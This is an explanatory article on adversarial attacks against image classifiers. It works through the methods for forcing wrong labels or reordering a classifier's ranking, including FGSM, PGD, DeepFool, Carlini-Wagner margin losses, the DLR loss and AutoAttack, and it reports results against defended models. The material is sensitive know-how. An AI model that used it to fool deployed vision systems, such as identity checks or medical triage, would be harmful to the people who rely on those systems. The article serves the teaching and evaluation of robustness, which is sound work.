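# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the top-ranked label and the rest of the ranking

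## What does a classifier's ranking contain, and which parts can an attack change?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that scores a photograph against a fixed list of classes and reports the class with the highest score as its label. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the photograph to alter those scores. The classifier then reports the wrong class, though a person may not notice the change. Most work on these attacks deals only with the reported label, but the other classes' scores change too, and some attacks deliberately target the lower ranks.

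NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known adversarial attacks to 1988, and by 2004 researchers were fooling spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label they chose. AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, correctly recognised every photograph in a series but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average change was less than two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values. In tests on handwritten digits, some altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, an effect now known as transfer.

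Random noise does far less damage than changes computed against the classifier. Gaussian noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier 51% accurate, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### From pixels to a ranking

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the network condenses these into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. A last layer then turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, write this last step as

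logits = A · features + B

where each row of A holds the weights of one class and B holds one constant per class. Every class draws on the same features. An attacker who alters the image therefore has no way to move one logit alone, because the change passes through the shared features and moves the other classes as well.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

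probability of class i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

A classifier's ranking orders the classes by score, with the highest score at rank 1. Softmax keeps that order, so logits and probabilities give the same ranking.

In this example, a classifier with only five classes receives a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird. The logits are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

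| Rank | Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | redshank (correct label) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.654 |
| 2 | ruddy turnstone (runner-up) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.241 |
| 3 | dowitcher | 3 | 20.1 | 0.089 |
| 4 | crane | 1 | 2.7 | 0.012 |
| 5 | mask (least-likely class) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

Redshank's logit is one higher than turnstone's, and crane's is one higher than mask's. In probabilities, the first gap is 0.413 and the second is 0.008. An interface that rounds to whole percentages would show almost none of the order at the bottom of the ranking, though the logits preserve it.

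Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 2.6 from all five leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the logits sum to zero. Real classifiers seem to produce logits with a sum near zero without this adjustment. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) found that the logits summed to almost zero in the vast majority of cases, for both natural and attacked images. When the sum stays near zero, one class's logit can rise only if others fall.

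### ImageNet and the first five places

Attacks are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its annual contest used 1,000 of the classes and about 1.2 million of the images, and attack papers mostly use the same 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the contest accepted five guesses per image because each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the image shows which of the two the label refers to.

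Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is ranked first. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the first five, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The organizers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers often measure accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) mostly did.

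Russakovsky and colleagues also found that top-1 and top-5 error put the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used top-5 error alone. That agreement need not hold under attack, because an attack can ruin top-1 accuracy without changing top-5 accuracy.

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, ran an ImageNet photograph of a redshank through four networks and printed the first 30 places of each ranking. All four networks ranked redshank first. Three had only wading birds in the top five, while DenseNet-121 put breakwater fifth and dowitcher, another wading bird, sixth. Further down, some labels don't resemble the bird. ResNet-50 ranked grey whale 6th and syringe 30th, DenseNet-121 ranked academic gown 8th, and the transformer network ViT-B ranked mask 16th. This is one photograph, but it suggests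 that the top few places reflect what the object looks like, while the lower places depend a good deal on the network.

Even a classifier's top five labels can include an unrelated class. In *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks*, Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022) show an image of a toy poodle for which the top four labels are all dogs and the fifth is "seat belt". They suggest that posture, perspective or background texture can cause this.

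### How much an attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attack must be limited in how much it can change the image, since an attacker free to replace the whole photograph could get any label. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the perturbation budget is the largest perturbation allowed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the norms commonly used to measure a perturbation's size. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

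The norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Changing one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives 1 in each norm, but shifting all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of only 0.031, an L2 norm of about 12.2, and an L0 norm that counts every pixel.

The 8/255 in that sum is the most familiar budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Paniagua and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, call it the commonly used threshold for a change that the eye does not notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, uses 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 4/255 for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues follow the custom of transfer studies and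 allow 16/255. Success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception exactly. They misled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a single step out of 255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why small changes to pixels can have a large effect on a score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by ε increases the score by ε × m × n. The increase therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

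In the redshank example, suppose the difference between mask's score and redshank's is a weighted total whose weights have an average size of 0.001. Changing each of the 150,528 values by 8/255 can then shift the difference by about 4.7. That nearly closes the gap of 5 between the top and bottom of the ranking. If the turnstone's weights are of similar size, it is also far more than enough to close the gap of 1 between redshank and turnstone. Deep networks are not weighted totals, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. They added that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all classes at once. If so, controlling many places in the ranking should be harder than controlling one.

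The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the system fully, including the network's parameters. The attacker can then calculate how each pixel affects each logit. Researchers study this case mainly as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images and read the replies. Score-based attacks use the scores in the replies, while decision-based attacks use only the reported label. Top-k feedback is an intermediate case in which the interface returns scores for only the k highest classes.

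### Four outcomes and the goals they define

Here are four things that an attack could do to the redshank ranking.

| Outcome | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | redshank | turnstone | dowitcher | crane | mask |
| Swap | turnstone | redshank | dowitcher | crane | mask |
| Mask first | mask | redshank | turnstone | dowitcher | crane |
| Redshank last | turnstone | dowitcher | crane | mask | redshank |
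| Chosen three | mask | crane | dowitcher | redshank | turnstone |

Small changes in the logits are enough for the swap. If redshank's logit drops from 5 to 4.4 and turnstone's rises from 4 to 4.6, their probabilities become 0.398 and 0.486, and the classifier wrongly reports turnstone.

An **untargeted attack** succeeds when any wrong label takes first place. All four outcomes qualify, since the definition doesn't restrict redshank's new rank. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that ordinary attacks sometimes only swap the top two classes. The success rate, which is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, could therefore be 100% even if the correct label is at rank 2 every time.

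A **targeted attack** succeeds only when the attacker's chosen wrong label ranks first. If the attacker chose mask, only "mask first" and "chosen three" count as successes. This is harder than an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner note that running a targeted attack against every wrong label and keeping the result with the smallest perturbation also gives an untargeted attack.

An **unordered top-k attack** changes which classes fill the first k places, regardless of their order. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two forms in *GSBA^K*. In the untargeted form, the correct label must leave the first k places. With k = 3, "redshank last" and "chosen three" succeed, while "swap" and "mask first" fail because redshank is still second. In the targeted form, a chosen set of k wrong labels must fill those places. "Chosen three" succeeds when the set is mask, crane and dowitcher, as would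 any of the five other orderings of those labels.

An **ordered top-k attack** also fixes the arrangement. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced the goal, which comes down to a chain of inequalities between logits. To put mask, crane and dowitcher first in that order, the attacker needs

- mask above crane
- crane above dowitcher
- dowitcher above redshank
- dowitcher above turnstone

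and the order of redshank and turnstone below them is free. With 1,000 classes there are 999 such inequalities, whatever the value of k. The choice of targets grows enormous as well: an attacker on ImageNet can pick about 994 million different ordered triples of wrong labels.

The goal behind "redshank last" is to push the correct label as far down the ranking as possible, with no single threshold for success. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by checking, for each k, whether the correct label has dropped out of the first k places. Success at a larger k guarantees success at k = 1, but the reverse is not guaranteed. For a targeted attack, they check only whether the chosen label has entered the first k places, so a larger k makes the test easier.

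These distinctions matter because some wrong answers are worse than others. Brama and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a green snake. One attack makes the classifier report "green mamba", which was already the runner-up on the unaltered image. Another makes it report "baseball", which had ranked 117th. Top-1 accuracy counts one error in either case, so telling the two apart requires measuring where the old and new labels ranked before and after the attack.

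### Who uses more than the first label

Tursynbek and colleagues list web search, recommendation systems and cloud services such as Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition as applications that typically give a user several likely labels, some of them hard to tell apart. If an attack only swaps the top two labels, it is a small nuisance to someone choosing among five suggestions, because the correct label is still in the list. If an attack pushes the correct label out of the top five, the user can no longer choose it.

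Attack papers also describe more dramatic, hypothetical settings. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues imagined a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk from medical images. An attacker who wants to delay treatment replaces a "very high" rating with the list "moderate, low, minimal", which looks coherent to the doctor reading it. A cruder attack might produce "low, very high, minimal" and make the doctor suspicious. Paniagua and colleagues call the cruder attack unordered, but its list still contains the original label, so it looks more like the result of an ordinary targeted attack on first place. The scenario also depends on a doctor or a later program reading the second and third entries. A tool that acted on the first category alone would fail just as badly under an ordinary targeted attack.

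The same doubt applies to face unlock. Paniagua and colleagues (2025) list it with medical triage and content moderation as systems that reason over whole ranked lists. But unlocking a phone ends in a yes or a no, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from controlling the tenth place in the ranking.

NIST observes that researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks only in the laboratory. Documented real-world attacks are cruder. NIST's examples include two in which the attackers sought a single verdict. In the second half of 2020, people made more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Attackers also cropped, masked or blurred images to fool a commercial detector of phishing pages.

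## How does an attack remove the correct label from first place?

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's. The attacker picks a loss, a quantity that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of this loss, which gives how fast the loss grows as each pixel value increases, and then change the pixels in the direction that raises it. The choice of loss affects how often the attack works, and the stopping rule affects where the correct label lands in the ranking.

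### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The early attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the loss that usually guides a classifier's training. For the correct label y it is

cross-entropy = −log(probability of y) = −logit y + log(sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j)

In the redshank example, the correct label has a probability of 0.654, so the cross-entropy is 0.42. Training changes the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

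Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the cross-entropy)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient in place of the weights in the weighted-sum argument, so it moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε. If cross-entropy were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget would raise it more. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM is the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. One such model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

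For a deep network, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and a long step can leave the region where it is useful. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), for example, top-1 error under FGSM on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) saw the same plateau on Inception v3 in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero only at a budget of around 128/255, at which people could not recognise the photographs either.

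### Many small steps: I-FGSM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and others call it I-FGSM:

next image = Clip(current image + α × sign(gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image))

Here α is the step size, and the Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. If ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value that started at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, and one that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. For an ε of 8 this gives 10 iterations, two more than a value needs to move by the full ε. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the iterated version was more effective than FGSM when ε was below 48, but raising ε further did not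 make it more effective.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used nearly the same update under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). The projection moves the image to the nearest point within the budget, which for an L∞ budget means clipping. They added a random start, so the attack begins at a random point inside the budget instead of at the original image. They also stated the aim explicitly as finding the highest cross-entropy anywhere within the budget.

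Such a search could easily get stuck, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Restarts still helped the attack a little. A digit classifier they had trained to resist attacks kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

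The conjecture holds less well for PGD as people run it in practice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that a fixed step size often makes the loss level off too early. The paper's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the image that produced that loss.

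Under an L0 budget, the attacker must also choose which pixels to change. In *Fast LapSum*, Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026) score every pixel of a megapixel image and let only the k highest-scoring pixels change. They call this selection "top-k", but it ranks pixels and is unrelated to top-k attacks on labels.

### DeepFool and the distance to a boundary

FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label.

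The boundary between the correct label y and a wrong class k is the set of images on which their logits tie. If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, the distance from the image to that boundary would be

distance to class k = (logit y − logit k) / ‖gradient of logit k − gradient of logit y‖

The numerator is the gap the wrong class has to close. The denominator is how much the gap closes per unit of movement when the image moves in the direction that closes it fastest. For an L∞ budget, the denominator is instead the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

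DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves the image to the nearest boundary. Since a deep network's logits aren't linear, the image usually doesn't land exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm repeats the calculation and the move from the new position until the label changes. It multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

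The formula also shows that rank is not distance. Suppose the gradient differences in the redshank example have these norms:

| Class | Rank | Logit gap to redshank | Norm of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruddy turnstone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| dowitcher | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

Dowitcher is further behind in the ranking, but its boundary is nearer to the image. If the boundaries of crane and mask are further away, the smallest successful perturbation makes dowitcher, rather than the runner-up, the new label. This is plausible for look-alike classes. The logits of two classes that depend on the same features rise and fall together, so closing even a small gap between them can take a relatively large perturbation.

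In 2015, DeepFool fooled GoogLeNet on ImageNet with perturbations that averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. FGSM needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, though it took 0.08 seconds per image compared with DeepFool's 0.8. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in L2. They also used a single ε for FGSM on all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image.

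### Why the correct label stops in second place

An attack may change the image gradually and stop as soon as any wrong label ranks first. Until then, the correct label has the highest logit. Logits change continuously with the pixels, so the wrong label's logit must equal the correct label's before it can exceed it. At the tie, all other classes have lower logits, unless a third class reaches the same logit at exactly the same time. Just past the tie, the new label is first and the correct label is second, with almost the same probability.

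With the numbers in the table, a step of 0.4 towards dowitcher's boundary closes dowitcher's gap of 2, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. The same step can close at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of turnstone's gap, which leaves turnstone at least 0.2 behind redshank. DeepFool's extra 2% lengthens the step to 0.408 and puts dowitcher's logit 0.04 above redshank's, which makes dowitcher only about 4% more probable than redshank.

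For a deep network, the argument is exact only if the attack stops at the first decision boundary it crosses. DeepFool checks the label after each full step, so a step that crosses two boundaries could leave the correct label in third place.

FGSM, by contrast, uses its whole perturbation budget in a single step, and PGD in its usual form continues to raise the cross-entropy after the label has changed, which lowers the correct label's probability further. Neither searches for a crossing, the point where the correct label ties with another for first place. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM made a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers, which is far from a tie. An attacker can shrink such a perturbation afterwards. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a search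 for a smaller ε along the same direction. If the search finds the first crossing on that line, the correct label is back in second place, but that crossing may not be the one nearest to the image.

### The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner

Cross-entropy is an indirect measure of whether an attack has worked. In a five-class ranking, the correct label can be first with a probability of 0.21, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.56, or second with a probability of 0.49, which gives only 0.71. An attack that raises cross-entropy may therefore spread probability across many wrong classes when it needs only one of them to rank above the correct label.

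A margin loss looks directly at the gap that decides the label. Carlini and Wagner introduced theirs for targeted attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, gives the untargeted form:

loss = max(logit y − highest other logit + κ, 0)

The attacker minimises this loss. With κ = 0, it starts at 1 in the redshank example and reaches 0 when the highest-scoring wrong label has the same score as the correct one. With a larger κ, the wrong label must lead by at least κ, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

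Carlini and Wagner combined such a loss with the size of the perturbation and minimised

(L2 norm of the perturbation)² + c × loss

The constant c sets the balance between the two. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the attack crosses the boundary with a larger perturbation than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. With κ = 0, the untargeted version ends close to a boundary, much as DeepFool does, and the second-place argument applies to it too.

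They also compared seven losses in targeted attacks on handwritten digits. For randomly chosen targets, attacks using cross-entropy needed an average L2 perturbation of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin between logits, although both succeeded every time. They attributed the difference to the changing size of the cross-entropy gradient, which averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest successful adversarial image, so no single value of c could work well along the whole path between them.

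### The difference-of-logits ratio

Cross-entropy has a worse weakness, which can make a fragile classifier look robust. Its gradient is

−(1 − probability of y) × gradient of logit y + sum over the other classes i of (probability of i × gradient of logit i)

When the correct label's probability is close to 1, every term is close to 0. A classifier can reach that state without becoming any harder to fool. Multiplying all the logits by ten, for example, doesn't change the ranking for any possible image, so the boundaries stay the same too. But it raises redshank's probability from 0.654 to 0.99995 and lowers the factor in front of its gradient from 0.346 to 0.000045.

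A small gradient alone doesn't weaken FGSM or PGD under an L∞ budget, because they use only its sign. They fail when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves turnstone with a probability of about exp(−1000), which standard computer arithmetic stores as exactly 0. The gradient is then also 0, so its sign is 0 and the pixels don't change.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry, so PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective and the model looked robust. Dividing the model's logits by a constant changed none of its decisions, but the same attack then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy.

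The margin loss avoids the softmax, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. In the sign convention of Croce and Hein, where the attacker maximises the loss, it is the highest other logit minus the correct label's logit. That is −1 for the redshank image and −10 after multiplication by ten. Their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin by the gap between the first and third logits in the current ranking:

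DLR = −(logit y − highest other logit) / (logit at rank 1 − logit at rank 3)

For the redshank image, the loss is −(5 − 4) / (5 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by ten gives −(50 − 40) / (50 − 30), which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the correct label is first and becomes positive once a wrong label ranks first. If the logits become 4.6 for turnstone, 4.4 for redshank and 3 for dowitcher, the loss is 0.125.

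The third logit fixes the scale and also affects which images the attack favours. The ratio gets closer to 0 when the second-highest logit approaches the correct label's logit while the third stays well below, so the attack favours images on which only one wrong class matches the correct label. An attack on first place therefore uses the third-ranked logit, but only as a reference for measuring the gap between the top two.

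Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models built to resist L∞ attacks. Against Auto-PGD, the models' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Against the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD, it was 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. Changing the loss affected accuracy more than changing the step rule. DLR did only slightly better than the margin loss on average. Its main benefit is consistency, since on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

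Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into a package, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. Two of them are Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR. Another, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can fool models whose defence works only by obscuring gradients. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

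### Success on undefended classifiers

In the 2010s, these methods already nearly always succeeded against networks with no defence. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 cut a digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner's attacks had succeeded 100% of the time on undefended networks, even when targeted, which is harder.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) helps to explain why such a small change is enough. It proves that in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, a single gradient step flips the decision on a given input with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of weights. For an input of N values, most of them not close to 0, the step's length is at most a constant times the input's L2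 length divided by √N, and the constant doesn't grow with N. Up to a constant factor, this is the shortest length that works in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that order.

The proof resembles the DeepFool formula. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability,

- the network's output is at most some constant a in size
- its gradient at the input has a norm of at least some constant C
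- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C

The gradient's norm is then at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. A more technical version of the argument covers the single step.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The weights are random, so the theorem describes networks before training. There are only two classes, so it doesn't cover the rest of a ranking. The number of layers is constant, the layers must not widen much from one to the next, and the input must be large enough. The activation function, which each layer applies to its sums, must be smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to ReLU.

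Even so, the predicted scale has the same order of magnitude as the perturbations found on trained networks. For a photograph of 150,528 values, 1/√N is about 0.26%, and DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet was 0.19%. The theorem does not specify its constant, so the closeness of the match is partly luck.

### Success on adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. At each step, PGD or a similar attack alters the training images, and the optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to label the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues published the standard version in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 45.8% for 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% for 30 steps with the margin loss.

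Researchers still test new defences in much the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner loss and AutoAttack, usually with a budget of 8/255.

RobustBench ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. For CIFAR-10 the attack is untargeted. The last column below gives the attack's success rate, which is the share of images the model labels correctly when unaltered but mislabels under attack. It equals one minus robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 row shows the leaderboard's first entry, and the other two rows come from a survey of the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

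| Images and L∞ budget | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

Typical models do worse than these. Across all listed entries, Bunzel found an average robust accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10, 32.12% on CIFAR-100 and 46.69% on ImageNet. The first and last rows of the table are not directly comparable because the ImageNet budget is half as large.

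The figures are also upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. For example, MeanSparse adds a filtering operation to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack, ranks it first. But a version of Auto-PGD adapted to the extra operation lowers the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second, behind the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks Bartoldson's model first on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it ranks a model by Wang and colleagues first instead of MeanSparse. The two MeanSparse figures in the table may therefore be somewhat too high.

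Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 73.71% at the same attack budget. The true gain is probably larger, because the older figure comes from PGD alone, a weaker test than AutoAttack. However, the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best undefended one. Part of that gap reflects different network designs, but when Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an undefended one of the same or the closest standard design, the robust models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average.

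## How does an attack force a chosen label into first place, and does that label's starting rank matter?

In a targeted attack, one chosen wrong label must score higher than every other class. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose an attacker wants the redshank classifier to report "mask" and moves the logits to 4 for turnstone, 3.5 for mask and 3 for redshank. Mask now outranks redshank, but the classifier wrongly reports "ruddy turnstone" instead of "mask", so the targeted attack has failed.

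The smallest perturbation that forces a given target is therefore never smaller than the smallest untargeted one. How much larger it is depends on the target, whose starting rank is a rough guide.

### Losses for a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem as a search for the smallest L2 perturbation that meets two conditions:

- the classifier gives the altered image the target label
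- every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

The second condition is a box constraint, so named because the valid images fill a high-dimensional box. The first is the awkward one. A label changes abruptly, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss and minimised

c × size of the perturbation + loss for the target label

The attack uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that can keep pixel values within set limits. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may not bring the target label into first place, so the attack searches over c. The result is approximate because a neural network's loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). If it were, the method would find the exact answer.

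The usual loss was the cross-entropy for the target t, which is −log(probability of t). It is 5.42 for mask on the unaltered redshank image, and the attack tries to lower it. The targeted version of FGSM differs from the untargeted one in the label and in one sign:

altered image = image − ε × sign(gradient of the cross-entropy for t)

At the start, the attack's gradient pushes mask's logit up with a weight of 0.996 and pushes the other logits down with weights equal to their probabilities: 0.654 for redshank, 0.241 for turnstone, 0.089 for dowitcher and 0.012 for crane. Most of the downward pressure therefore falls on the top-ranked classes. If redshank's probability shrinks and turnstone's grows, the pressure shifts to turnstone.

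Carlini and Wagner used the margin between logits instead:

loss = max(highest other logit − logit t, −κ)

For mask, this starts at 5. The confidence constant κ again sets the target lead. With κ = 2, mask has to lead the next-highest label by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as that label. Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 in their main comparisons and raised it when they wanted images that would also fool other models.

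To satisfy the box constraint, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel value. Stored images also require each value to be a multiple of 1/255, and rounding can spoil a perturbation this small. When it did, they repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

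The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an older targeted method, gives the bottom of the ranking too much weight. It changes as few pixels as possible, choosing pairs that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the other logits. Carlini and Wagner point out that this treats every logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least-likely class's logit by 15, JSMA does not make the change, even though the least-likely class may be far from first place.

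### Easy and hard targets

A targeted attack's results depend on who picks the targets. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported three cases:

- best case: attack every wrong class and keep the easiest
- average case: pick one wrong class at random
- worst case: attack every wrong class and keep the hardest

The ImageNet experiments used a sample of 100 target classes per image, because attacking all 999 wrong classes would have taken too long. The true best and worst cases must be at least as far apart as the sampled ones. The experiments also used only photographs that the network, Inception v3, had labelled correctly, because otherwise the best case would have included images that needed no change.

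Their attacks reached every target, with these average perturbations:

| Images | Measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | pixels changed (L0) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Measured by L2 distance, the hardest target label needed about twice the perturbation of the easiest on handwritten digits, three times on CIFAR-10 and seven times on ImageNet. The gap is probably widest on ImageNet because its longer list of classes contains both closer look-alikes and more remote classes. Even the hardest ImageNet targets needed an L∞ change of only about 2.5 steps out of 255.

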